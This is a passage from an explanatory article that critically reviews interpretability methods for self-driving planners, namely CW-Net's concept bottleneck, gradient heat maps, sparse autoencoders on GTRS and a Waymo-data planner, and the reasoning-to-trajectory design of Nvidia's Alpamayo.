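This design is a concept bottleneck, because everything that influences the score has to pass through a list of named quantities. The researchers froze the rest of the planner, so training changed only C and R′. They trained C to match labels that give the type of each recorded scene, such as "close to cyclist". They trained R′ to prefer the trajectory that the original planner had chosen. If that trajectory is number b, the usual way to do this is to make the following quantity small:

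L = −ln(exp(r′_b) / Σᵢ exp(r′ᵢ))

The fraction is a softmax over the candidates. When the original planner's choice gets nearly all of the probability, L is close to zero. R′ therefore learns to copy the original planner, including its mistakes, and human driving influences it only indirectly. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the training data for the concepts contained 130 million example scenes, each with several labelled concepts.

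### Two trajectories scored by hand

C outputs logits, which are raw scores that can take any value. A formula converts each logit c into the percentage on the screen. One common choice is p = 1/(1 + e^−c), which turns 0 into 50% and −5 into 0.7%. R′ uses the logits rather than the percentages.

The table shows how two candidates score for a car on an empty road. The numbers are invented, and R′ is assumed to be a simple weighted sum. The percentages are in brackets.

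| Concept | Weight | Keep speed | Brake to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 1.0 | 0.2 (55%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| Close to another vehicle | 0.5 | −1.0 (27%) | −1.0 (27%) |
| Close to cyclist | 0.2 | −5.0 (0.7%) | −5.0 (0.7%) |
| Score | | −1.3 | −0.5 |

For keeping speed, the sum is 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1.0) + 0.2 × (−5.0) = −1.3. Braking scores higher, at −0.5, so the car brakes. The screen shows the percentages for braking: 73%, 27% and 0.7%.

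The whole difference between the two scores comes from "approaching stopped vehicle". "Close to another vehicle" lowers both scores by 0.5, so its 27% doesn't help explain why the car braked. Even a concept at 95% would have no effect on the choice if its value were the same for every candidate. The screen shows only the chosen candidate's values, so a driver can't tell which concepts affected the choice.

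### The same driving, with unreliable labels

Kenny and colleagues compared CW-Net with the original planner in closed-loop simulations on nuPlan, a large benchmark built from recorded driving. The results differed by less than 1% on every measure. The original planner was competitive with the leading entries in the nuPlan competition, although it was somewhat weak at starting from a standstill.

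The concepts were much less accurate. In the 2024 preprint, the classifier's mean accuracy was 54% on recordings kept out of training. It detected 77% of the cases in which a concept applied (recall), but when it reported a concept, the label agreed 23% of the time (precision). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31.

Some of these errors may lie in the labels. If a recording is labeled "approaching stopped vehicle" and nobody noted the cyclist beside the car, a correct report of the cyclist counts as a mistake. The figures are also averages, and accuracy may be much higher for some concepts than for others. But The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the supplement to the Nature paper also shows classification errors, so the problem remained in the final version.

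### Where the car drove

MIT News reports that the road tests took place on a private track, but Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an article for Motional, writes that the car collected data both on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. Tomov's account is probably more reliable, because he is a Motional engineer and one of the study's two senior authors.

Both accounts can be right. Kenny and colleagues state that all their tests took place on a closed course or a private lot. The Rundown adds that a person drove the car while it recorded on public roads, and MIT News reports that the online studies used situations from the roads of Las Vegas. Most likely, CW-Net controlled the car only on closed ground, and the Las Vegas recordings were used in the online studies. The claim about the human driver comes from a secondary source, but it fits the other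 accounts. If it is correct, these tests don't show how CW-Net drives in public traffic.

On the closed course, a safety driver sat ready to take over while a support engineer and a researcher ran the tests. The screen showed a map with the detected objects, the planned trajectory and the concept percentages. The planner was an early experimental version with what Tomov calls "notable gaps", so its faults are not evidence about Motional's current robotaxis.

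### Three unexplained stops

In the first of the three episodes, the car kept stopping just before a zone where pedestrians are picked up and dropped off. The driver thought the zone was the reason. But there were parked cars nearby, and the screen showed a high percentage for "close to another vehicle". The driver took the wheel, moved the car further from the parked cars and switched self-driving back on. The percentage fell and the car set off.

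This fits the explanation on the screen, but moving the car changed its position relative to everything around it, possibly including the zone. Moving the parked cars instead would have isolated the cause better. The car was also running a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier runs alongside the scoring and doesn't determine the choice, so the percentage could not have caused the stop. It may still have been a good sign of what the planner was responding to.

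The second episode provides better evidence. At another spot the car braked next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The concept "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers repeated the run without the cone, the car stopped in the same place. After aligning the two runs in time, Kenny and colleagues measured a distance between their curves of 1.12 for the concept's percentage and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events. Across all the tests, the car tended to slow down when this concept rose above 50%.

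Because the researchers changed only the cone, they could rule it out as the cause. They did not identify what about the empty ground made the network treat it as a stopped vehicle.

The last episode involved a cyclist. The driver drove toward the cyclist manually and switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped for the cyclist every time, but the concept "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit the rider. A separate rule-based system overruled the planner and stopped the car.

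The low percentage made the driver more careful, but the researchers found only afterwards that the planner lacked the inputs to detect the cyclist, as The Rundown also points out. MIT News nevertheless credits CW-Net's explanations with revealing this. Kenny and colleagues suggest two other possible reasons for the low value: too few training scenes with cyclists, or a poorly chosen formula for training the classifier. An engineer would fix each of these three problems differently, but the screen would have shown less than 1% in every case.

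### How much the concepts explain

MIT News and Tomov call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful. In the main design, this is true only of the step from concept values to decision. R′ receives only the concept values, so they fully determine which candidate is chosen. An engineer can lower the value for "approaching stopped vehicle", recalculate the scores and see whether the car would still choose to brake. An explanation that a language model writes after a decision isn't guaranteed to reflect what caused it.

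Tomov goes further, saying, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." The cyclist episode contradicts this, because the rule-based system braked against the planner's choice. The part that proposes candidates can also be responsible, because if every candidate brakes, the car will brake whatever the concepts are. After the planner chose a trajectory, the test car used software described in *Lab2Car* (2024), which treats the trajectory as a rough sketch. The software converts the sketch into limits on where the car may be at each moment, then computes the actual motion within them.

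CW-Net doesn't make the steps before the concepts any easier to interpret. It can show that the car is stopping because the scene resembles training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show why the network treats them as similar. Their earlier method, the prototype-wrapper network, compared each situation with particular recorded examples. Seeing which recordings matched the empty ground by the cone might have given an engineer a better idea of what to look for. The researchers suggest combining the two methods.

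A concept value can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers who study concept bottlenecks call leakage. In the table of two candidates, suppose the cyclist logit for braking is −10 instead of −5. The screen would show "close to cyclist" at below 1% either way, so the concept would appear to be absent. But the score for braking would fall from −0.5 to −1.5, below the −1.3 for keeping speed, and the car would keep its speed instead of braking.

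CW-Net's design makes some leakage hard to avoid. The labels describe types of scene, and the scene is the same for every candidate. A classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would give all the candidates the same concept values, and R′ would have no way to choose between them. The choice has to depend on differences that the scene labels don't define. These differences may still be sensible. For example, braking smoothly behind a stationary van looks more like a recording of "approaching stopped vehicle" than driving into the van does. But the labels don't require the values to differ in this way.

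The test results also suggest leakage. The driving hardly changed with a classifier that had 23% precision, although it should have become noticeably worse if R′ used the concepts only as their names imply. Gaps in the labels may explain part of this, but R′ may also be using patterns in the values that have little to do with the names. To test this, researchers could add random noise to the values, too little to visibly change the percentages, and repeat the simulations. If the car drove much worse, its choices would depend on differences that a driver can't see.

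Situations missing from the list of concepts are another problem, because the planner can take them into account only through the concepts on the list. As the car pulls up behind a stopped school bus, "approaching stopped vehicle" might rise to 90%. Without a concept for a bus with its red lights flashing, the screen would look much the same whether the car may pass the bus or must wait for it. The developer could add that concept, but somebody would have to think of it first. Researchers can find features inside a network without labels or such a list, although someone still has to work out what the features mean.

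Finally, the explanations are faithful only to CW-Net. In the 2024 preprint, Kenny and colleagues also call the explanation of the cone episode faithful to the underlying planner. That is true of the frozen layers, which CW-Net shares, but R′ is a copy of the original scoring layer trained to make the same choices. The difference of less than 1% in simulation is an average over mostly ordinary driving, so CW-Net and the original planner could disagree in many rare scenes without changing it much. If a company let its original planner drive and ran CW-Net beside it for the explanations, they would no longer be guaranteed to be faithful to the planner driving the car.

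### From a corrected belief to a prediction

For the 2024 preprint, Kenny and colleagues tested the explanations online on 120 people, who followed simulated versions of the three road episodes. One group received CW-Net's explanation and the other a generic one, so both had a similar amount to take in. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken belief, such as that the cone had made the car stop.

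The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation (standard deviation 1.63) and 5.46 with the generic one (0.89). The difference is 1.58 times the typical spread within the groups, a measure called Cohen's d, and researchers commonly call 0.8 large. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the CW-Net group would agree less with the mistaken belief than a random person from the other group about 87% of the time.

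The effect is large, but people who read that the planner detected a stopped vehicle will naturally doubt that the cone was responsible, whether or not the explanation is true. The study could have tested for this by showing a third group a plausible but false concept. If that group's ratings had dropped just as far, the study would have measured people's willingness to believe the screen.

The ratings also concern stops that had already happened. Someone who no longer believes the cone caused the stop can predict that the car will stop at the same spot without it, as it did in the road test. But they can't predict where else the car will brake for a vehicle that isn't there, because nobody knows what triggered the concept. A safety driver could treat a rise in "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road as a warning, but the concept's precision is so low that this might often be a false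 alarm.

With the cyclist, a more accurate belief about the planner could have led to a worse prediction. A driver who wrongly thought the planner was responding to the cyclist would have expected the car to stop, which it did every time. A driver who had worked out from the screen that the planner was ignoring the cyclist, but didn't know about the backup system, would have expected a collision. The second driver would still have been safer, because a backup may fail or act too late at a higher speed. But the first driver would have scored higher in a study that only tested whether people could predict if the car would stop.

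The 2026 work tested prediction more directly. According to MIT News, CW-Net's explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict the car's behavior. The Rundown describes two online studies, one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another on situational awareness with 99 people who had passed attention checks. The larger study compared the concepts with information about speed and steering, which is a tougher comparison than a generic explanation because a change in speed or steering is itself a clue to what the car will do next. The researchers also reported an improvement for surprising events.

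These studies are the best evidence that the concepts help people predict what the driving system will do. But neither account gives an effect size, and "significantly" means only that the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If a person was driving in the Las Vegas recordings, the studies also share the main weakness of open-loop tests, because participants never saw the car in a situation caused by the planner's mistakes.

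In a moving car, a prediction also has to come in time. On their project page, quoted by The Rundown, the researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a small number of scenarios with one type of planner, and note that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. At 10 metres per second, a driver who looks at the screen for two seconds travels 20 metres without watching the road. An engineer can study the same percentages after the drive and use them to choose the next test, as the researchers did when they removed the cone.

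## Heat maps and sparse features inside driving networks

Some tools for examining a finished planner, unlike CW-Net, need no new scoring layer or list of concepts. A heat map marks the parts of the camera image that seem to affect the network's output most. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's internal activity into features, which people then try to name.

### Heat maps from gradients

The simplest heat map measures how sensitive an output is to each pixel. If S is the output, such as the score of a trajectory, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map's value at that pixel is

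Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

This gradient is the change in S per unit change in xᵢ, for very small changes. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. If S = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, where x₁ is a pixel on a pedestrian and x₂ is a pixel in the sky, the gradients are 3 and 0.1, so the pedestrian pixel is bright on the map and the sky pixel is dark.

In a real network the gradient depends on the image and can be misleading. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂ but cannot exceed 1, and both pixels are at 1. A small change to either pixel does not change the output, so both gradients are zero, even though blacking out both pixels would lower the output from 1 to 0. For the same reason, a pedestrian the network has recognised with near certainty can be dark on the map. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by adding up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one.

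Nvidia's PilotNet, an early end-to-end model, turned one front-camera image into a steering command. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, mapped which parts of the image influenced the steering, without using gradients. For each of the five layers that scan the image for local patterns, they averaged the activity at each position to make one map. They enlarged the top layer's map to fit the layer below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the image. A spot on the final map is bright only if the matching area is active in every layer. The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on a road without markings, the parked cars along its side. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, a kind of object the researchers believed was not in the training data.

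To check the maps, the researchers moved the highlighted regions of 200 images sideways and left the rest in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole image, and much less when they moved only the background. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together contained most of what PilotNet steered by. But the researchers moved all of the regions at once, with a margin of 30 pixels, so the lane markings alone could have produced the result. They didn't move the construction vehicle by itself, so they didn't show that it affected the steering. Their method also leaves out the last three layers, which turn the features into a steering command, so the map would have looked the same even if those layers had steered the car towards the parked cars.

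### Maps of networks with random weights

A convincing heat map may have little to do with what a network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods of making these maps by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change.

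As researchers randomised parts of the network, the maps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which takes the gradient at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, gave almost the same maps throughout. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several parts had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training.

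The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape was unrelated to its label.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes depends on the task. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. Street scenes also contain many objects, so a method that failed in 2018 may still work for driving. To find out, a developer would have to run the check on its own network and images. Passing would show that the map depends on what the network learned, but not that the map is right.

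### Heat maps in simulated towns

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried to train a network with more informative heat maps. They took TCP, which drives in the CARLA simulator using one front camera, and added a training term that rewards internal features for responding to different parts of the image. They then compared the heat maps with boxes drawn around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights.

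In four simulated towns, TCP's maps covered 6% to 9% of the area of these boxes on average, and the new network's maps covered 27% to 33%. For both networks, only 1% to 2% of the highlighted area lay inside the boxes, so the new network's maps must have highlighted several times more area overall. Much of the increase was on the road surface, where the overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) rose from about 0.02 to between 0.30 and 0.41. Highlighting the road is reasonable for a driving network, but box coverage alone does not show that a map singles out the boxes, because a map that highlighted the entire image would cover them completely.

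Mirzaie and Rosenhahn made the maps with EigenCam, which shows the strongest pattern in a layer's activity without using the network's output. They therefore measured separately whether the amount of highlighting was related to steering. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.19 for the network's two steering signals, so the highlighting accounts for about 1.5% and 3.5% of the variation in steering. For TCP, the correlations were −0.22 and −0.06. The researchers count the change from negative to positive as an improvement. Their reason is not obvious, since the sign of a steering value only distinguishes left from right, and TCP's maps account for about three times as much of the variation in the first signal.

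The new network drove better than TCP, scoring 70.7 on the secret routes of CARLA's public leaderboard, compared with 58.6 for the researchers' own rerun of TCP. Others have reported scores of 48 and 69 for TCP, so implementation details may explain some of the gain.

On a second set of routes, the new network ran more stop signs than TCP, 0.14 per kilometre against 0.09. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn reply that most of the stop signs there are painted on the road and visible only briefly, and that TCP obeyed more of them only because it drove more slowly. They may well be right, but a heat map couldn't settle the matter. It could show that the network responded to the marking, but not that it treated the marking as an instruction to stop.

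The same problem would arise with a map that is bright over a stopped school bus. The network may have registered the flashing lights, or only a large yellow object. The bus may have raised the score for waiting or the score for driving around it. All of these could produce much the same map, but they lead to different behaviour at the next bus. Some influences, such as the car's own speed, aren't in the image.

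### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity inside the network instead of the pixels. At a chosen layer, the activity for one scene is a list of numbers, x. The sparse autoencoder rewrites it in two steps:

z = TopK(Wx)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

W is a table of learned weights, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each dᵢ is a learned pattern of activity, and the m patterns form the dictionary. The number zᵢ, called a feature, is the strength of pattern i in this scene. Training keeps the driving network frozen and makes the average of ‖x − x̂‖² small, so that a few patterns add up to something close to the original activity. Some versions penalise the sum of the features instead of keeping a fixed number of them.

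A toy layer with two units and three patterns illustrates the idea. The patterns are (1, 0) for a car ahead, (0, 1) for a red light and (0.6, 0.8) for a cyclist. W scores how well each pattern matches the layer's activity by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products. TopK then keeps only the pattern with the highest score.

| Scene | Activity x | Match with car, light, cyclist | Feature kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
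|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | (1, 0) | 1.0, 0, 0.6 | Car, 1.0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Cyclist | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | Cyclist, 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| School bus, lights flashing | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8, 0.6, 0.96 | Cyclist, 0.96 | (0.58, 0.77) | 0.08 |

The first unit is active in all three scenes, so it has no single meaning, but the features distinguish the car from the cyclist. The dictionary has no pattern for the bus, so the bus appears as a cyclist, and the error is small enough to overlook.

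Training doesn't name the features, and the names in the example are invented. People name a feature by looking at the scenes in which it is strongest and deciding what those scenes have in common. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, calls a feature interpretable only if its values match the presence or absence of a single concept, but the formulas don't guarantee such a match.

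*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test much like the one for heat maps. It compares fully trained sparse autoencoders for language models with versions in which one part stays frozen at random values. The frozen versions were only modestly worse at reconstructing the model's activity, and they trailed by just 3% to 8% at predicting a label from five features. Good reconstruction or predictive features are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

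### A rear camera that made no difference

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on GTRS and iPad, two research planners that score candidate trajectories. They used the activations from just before the scoring step, where each candidate has its own vector. For GTRS, they chose a dictionary of 256 features, up to 64 of which can be active at once.

Some features responded to cars ahead, others to junctions or straight roads. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was strongly active although the planner chose to go straight. The researchers traced the chosen trajectory's score back through the network and found that this feature had lowered the score. CW-Net's screen would have shown only that such a concept was present.

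Motzkus and Bernhard also removed individual inputs to see which features changed. Removing iPad's rear camera changed none of them. They also found no measurable gradient from the planner's output back to that camera, so iPad had apparently learned to drive without using it. Training on the NAVSIM recordings did not require iPad to use the rear view, and the researchers think other planners trained on them may not use it either.

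This could matter when an ambulance comes up from behind. Engineers could have found the gap without a sparse autoencoder if they had thought to compare the planned trajectories with and without the rear images.

### A car ahead and the traffic-light score

GTRS gives each candidate several sub-scores, for example for avoiding collisions and for obeying traffic lights. To find out which features each sub-score depends on, Motzkus and Bernhard used circuit analysis, which traces the connections that produce a particular output. For a sub-score f, a quick estimate of the effect of feature i is

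αᵢ = ∂f/∂zᵢ · (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

where z̄ᵢ is the feature's average value. If the feature is 2.0 in a scene, averages 0.5 and has a gradient of 0.04, setting it to its average should lower the sub-score by about 0.06. For the features with the largest estimates, the researchers made the change and recomputed the sub-score:

Iᵢ = average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ set to z̄ᵢ)|

They then kept only the links above a set fraction of the strongest link for that sub-score.

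The features Motzkus and Bernhard had named "car ahead" influenced every sub-score. Their influence on the collision sub-scores was much stronger for candidates that would have hit the car, as it should be. But one of these features, number 58, also influenced the traffic-light sub-score. Motzkus and Bernhard explain that a car close in front often means that a junction or a red light is near. If GTRS relies on this cue, it has learned a shortcut that could fail at a red light with no car in front, or behind a driver who runs the light.

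The measurement shows that feature 58 affects the sub-score, but people chose the name "car ahead" by looking at scenes. If the feature also responds to the junction itself, its link to traffic lights makes more sense. The researchers measured each feature only in the ten scenes where it was most active, so its usual influence may be smaller. An engineer could test the explanation by comparing images of one junction with and without the car in front, and with the light red or green. The benchmark probably wouldn't expose the shortcut, because GTRS already scores 99.9% for obeying traffic lights.

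Part of the difficulty comes from how GTRS defines its sub-scores. The traffic-light sub-score is at its maximum when the scene has no traffic light, so a high value mostly reflects the absence of evidence for a violation. Tools that trace strong activity work poorly on this kind of output. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future planners should predict violations instead and convert the result afterwards. This change seems easy to make.

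### Three features removed

The circuit analysis also singled out feature 177, which had a negative influence on several sub-scores. Motzkus and Bernhard set it to zero in every scene, along with features 59 and 71, whose activity was closely correlated with its own.

| Measure on NAVSIM | GTRS with sparse autoencoder | With three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
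| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No collision that is the car's fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

GTRS without a sparse autoencoder scores 0.524, so the altered version beats the original planner too, and nobody had to retrain it.

The researchers scored the altered planner on NAVSIM's evaluation data. They don't state which recordings they used to choose the three features. If they used the evaluation data, part of the gain may be luck that wouldn't carry over to new scenes. Choosing the features on half of the drives and scoring on the other half would rule this out. They also don't report the effect of removing three random features.

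Such comparisons are needed because the score also changes a lot with other factors, such as dictionary size. With a dictionary of 1,024 features and nothing removed, GTRS scored 0.552, already better than the original, but with one of 128 features it scored 0.418. That difference is larger than the gain from removing the three features.

The altered planner also makes less progress, which Motzkus and Bernhard describe as more conservative behaviour, and a slower car has less opportunity to leave the road or hit something. A planner that favoured slower candidates might have improved as much, and comparing the two would show whether the choice of features mattered. Motzkus and Bernhard never identify what feature 177 responds to, so this repair doesn't explain the fault. Removing the feature everywhere also removes it from any rare scene in which it helps, and that loss would barely change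 an average score.

### Features that follow the route command

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues at Purdue University (2026) worked with Waymo's dataset of rare scenes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. They built a planner that uses one front camera and earned a Rater Feedback Score of 7.77 on the hidden test. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the planner's activity just before it proposes trajectories. The autoencoder has 384 features, 24 of which are active at a time.

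Features that tended to be active together formed four groups. From the most active group alone, the researchers could tell whether the route went straight, left or right in 98.3% of the validation images. The planner receives the route command as an input, so this result shows that the command remains easy to find among the features, not that the planner interpreted the road. Always answering "straight" would be right for between 78% and 89% of the images, a range implied by the accuracies for straight routes (99.8%), left turns (92.9%) and right turns (86.4%). The groups also separated slow from fast driving, but the car's past motion is an input too.

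To measure how much the features depend on the image, the researchers ran each of 9,000 images with all three commands and two past motions, standing still and driving at 6 metres per second. They then estimated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Command alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Command and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
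| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

Inputs act in combination when the effect of one depends on another. For example, a command to turn left may change the features more at a junction than on a straight road. About a third of the variation involves the image, and the rest does not depend on what the camera shows.

These shares depend on how strongly the researchers varied each input, and many of the combinations, such as a left-turn command where there is nowhere to turn, rarely occur in traffic. The shares also don't measure how important an input is, since a red light may change only a few features slightly and still determine whether the car stops.

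### Turning a green light red

A more direct test is to edit the image and keep the other inputs the same. Investigators would have had to do this after the Tempe crash if an end-to-end model had been driving. Gagvani and colleagues automated the test, using an object detector and a language model to choose a suitable edit for each scene and an image generator to make it. They edited 615 of 1,000 scenes, turning a green light red in 193, adding a pedestrian in 145 and adding a stop sign in 46.

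In one example, the red light changed the planned trajectory from driving on to a full stop, and a few features changed greatly. In another, an added stop sign shortened the trajectory. Comparing the trajectories gives strong evidence that the planner uses these cues in those scenes, and requires no sparse autoencoder. The features add a clue to what changed inside the network.

The edits can also go wrong. In one example, the image generator put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the street and deleted several parked cars, so the planner could have responded to any of these changes. In another, a clearly visible stop sign hardly shortened the trajectory. The researchers were right to publish these failures, but they don't report how many of the 193 red lights made the planner stop. They also don't report edits to something irrelevant, such as the colour of a wall, which would show how much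 of the response comes from the editing itself.

### Raising one feature by hand

Researchers can also steer a planner by changing a feature directly. Gagvani and colleagues raised one feature at a time and recomputed the trajectory:

zᵢ′ = max(0, zᵢ + α·sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is roughly how much the feature usually varies when it is active, and α was 0.5, 1 or 2. Some features had very regular effects. For example, raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where it was most active. Yet this feature belongs to a group that the researchers associate with fast, straight driving, which might have led someone to expect less braking.

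If features are reliable controls, raising one that normally rises when a light turns red should make the car brake. Gagvani and colleagues compared features' responses to scene edits with their effects on braking, using the features that responded most to red lights, added stop signs and added pedestrians. The directions agreed in 61% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. The researchers list this relationship among their limitations and call it "positively aligned but moderate in magnitude", though "weak" would be more accurate. A real red light changes many features together, which may be why raising one alone often has a different effect.

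The researchers also trained a small network that uses the features to correct the planner's scores, and it reduced the average displacement error by 3.44%. The same kind of correction based on the raw activity reduced it by 2.74%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the sparse autoencoder.

All of these tests were open-loop, as the researchers acknowledge, so nobody knows whether adjusting feature 137 would make a car brake smoothly or abruptly.

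### Looking for the rare feature

For edge cases, these tools are most useful for suggesting tests. Feature 58 suggests testing red lights with no car in front, and the rear-camera result suggests testing vehicles approaching from behind. Engineers can run both tests without trusting the names of any features. Predicting the network's response to a rare scene from the features is much harder, because the dictionary would need a feature for whatever makes the scene unusual, and somebody would have to recognise that feature.

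Gagvani and colleagues dropped 125 of their 384 features before forming the groups, because each was active in less than 0.5% of the validation images. This is statistically reasonable, since correlations based on a few images are unreliable. But 0.5% of the 106,360 images is 532, and each validation recording contains about 222 images, so a feature active throughout two recordings of a flashing school bus, and nowhere else, would have been dropped. Of the 125 features, 44 were never active. The other 81 were rare, and without them the groups describe only what is common in the dataset, even though it consists of rare scenes.

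The feature may also be missing from the dictionary. Rare scenes contribute little to the sparse autoencoder's average error, as in imitation learning, so training usually reduces that error more by using a feature for something common. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes such a case in a collection of bird photographs. The researchers looked for a feature that matched purple underparts, but none of the four images they retrieved showed a bird with them. They attribute this to the small number of such birds in the data. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised sparse autoencoders meant to represent frequent and rare concepts more evenly. A driving developer could try this for school buses, but would first need to know that school buses were the problem.

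A dictionary with a small reconstruction error can still lose information that matters for driving. The one Motzkus and Bernhard chose for GTRS reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the planner's activity, yet inserting it lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. A rare scene could depend on the information that was lost. The researchers also chose the dictionary partly for how well its features tracked the car's speed, acceleration and route command, which doesn't show how well it represents unusual objects.

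A larger dictionary can represent rarer patterns, but Motzkus and Bernhard warn that it is also more likely to memorise particular drives. If a feature is active in only one recording, and that recording shows a flashing school bus, the feature might represent the bus or that particular street. An engineer would need a second recording of such a bus, on a different street, to tell which.

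## A driving model that explains itself in words: Nvidia's Alpamayo

A vision-language-action model writes its explanation in ordinary sentences, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features have no names until people study them, and CW-Net can display only the concepts on its list. It is a language model that also takes in images and outputs an action, which in a car is a trajectory. Nvidia's Alpamayo, one such model, might write "slow down because a cyclist is merging" and then output a trajectory that slows. A passenger who reads this will assume the car is braking because of the cyclist. Researchers can test that assumption by editing the sentence or the images.

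Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design. In January 2026 Nvidia announced Alpamayo 1, an open model that it says has 10 billion weights. Alpamayo 1.5 followed, and in June 2026 Nvidia announced Alpamayo 2 Super. This newest model has 34 billion weights, of which Nvidia assigns 32 billion to the part that reasons and 2 billion to the part that produces the trajectory. Nvidia's *LLM Info* presents Alpamayo as a teacher, a large model that developers use to train smaller ones for the car. If a smaller model does the driving, Alpamayo's sentence about a scene doesn't explain what the smaller model did.

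### Labelling the reasons

To teach the model to write reasons, Nvidia built a dataset of 700,000 video segments, each with a short explanation of why the driver acted as they did. Suppose a recorded driver brakes for a merging cyclist. An annotator first watches only the two seconds of video that end about half a second before the braking, and notes what might matter, such as the cyclist's position and movement. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and chooses at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a list of 15. Here the decision is to yield, and the annotator writes a sentence linking it to the cyclist. This order prevents the annotator from citing something that happened only after the driver had reacted.

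People labelled or checked roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. Nvidia used GPT-5 to grade the labels, and the model's grades matched human ones 92% of the time. That is good agreement, but a model that grades labels it wrote may repeat its mistakes.

Each label is an outsider's reconstruction of why a human driver acted. The model therefore learns to write what an annotator would write, which may differ from what caused its own trajectory. Annotators who follow the guidelines also prefer the nearest cause. If a car waits behind another at a red light, they should name the stopped car and not the light. Such an explanation wouldn't help an engineer find out whether the car would stop at a red light with no car ahead, which was the doubt about GTRS.

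### From sentence to trajectory

Alpamayo-R1 first writes its sentence. A second network, the action expert, then produces 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the car turns. The action expert starts with random numbers and corrects them repeatedly:

a_(t+δ) = a_t + δ · v(a_t, o, c)

Here a_t is the list of accelerations and curvatures at stage t, o is the camera images and the car's recent motion, c is the sentence, and v is the correction that the action expert computes. With δ = 0.1, ten corrections turn the random numbers into a plan, and a simple formula for vehicle motion converts the plan into positions. In Nvidia's speed test, which used five corrections, the whole process took 99 milliseconds, including 70 for writing the sentence.

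The correction v depends on both o and c, so the images can affect the trajectory without going through the sentence. CW-Net has a bottleneck that prevents the images from bypassing its concepts in this way, but Alpamayo does not. Alpamayo can therefore state the right reason and plan the wrong trajectory, or the reverse.

### Rewarding agreement between words and action

Imitating the labelled examples leaves many mismatches, so *Alpamayo-R1* adds a stage of reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model produces several sentences, each paired with a trajectory. Software scores the pairs, and training makes the model more likely to produce those that score above average.

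The score has three parts. For the first, another language model grades the sentence from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the labelled one. The second scores the trajectory, with penalties for collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human's path. The third measures whether the sentence and the trajectory agree. Software translates the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate", and extracts the intended action from the sentence. This part of the score is 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 otherwise.

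With the cyclist sentence, a trajectory that slows in the lane scores 1 and one that keeps its speed scores 0. The agreement check compares the trajectory only with the stated manoeuvre, not with the reason given for it, so "slow down because a dog is in the road" would also score 1 for the slowing trajectory.

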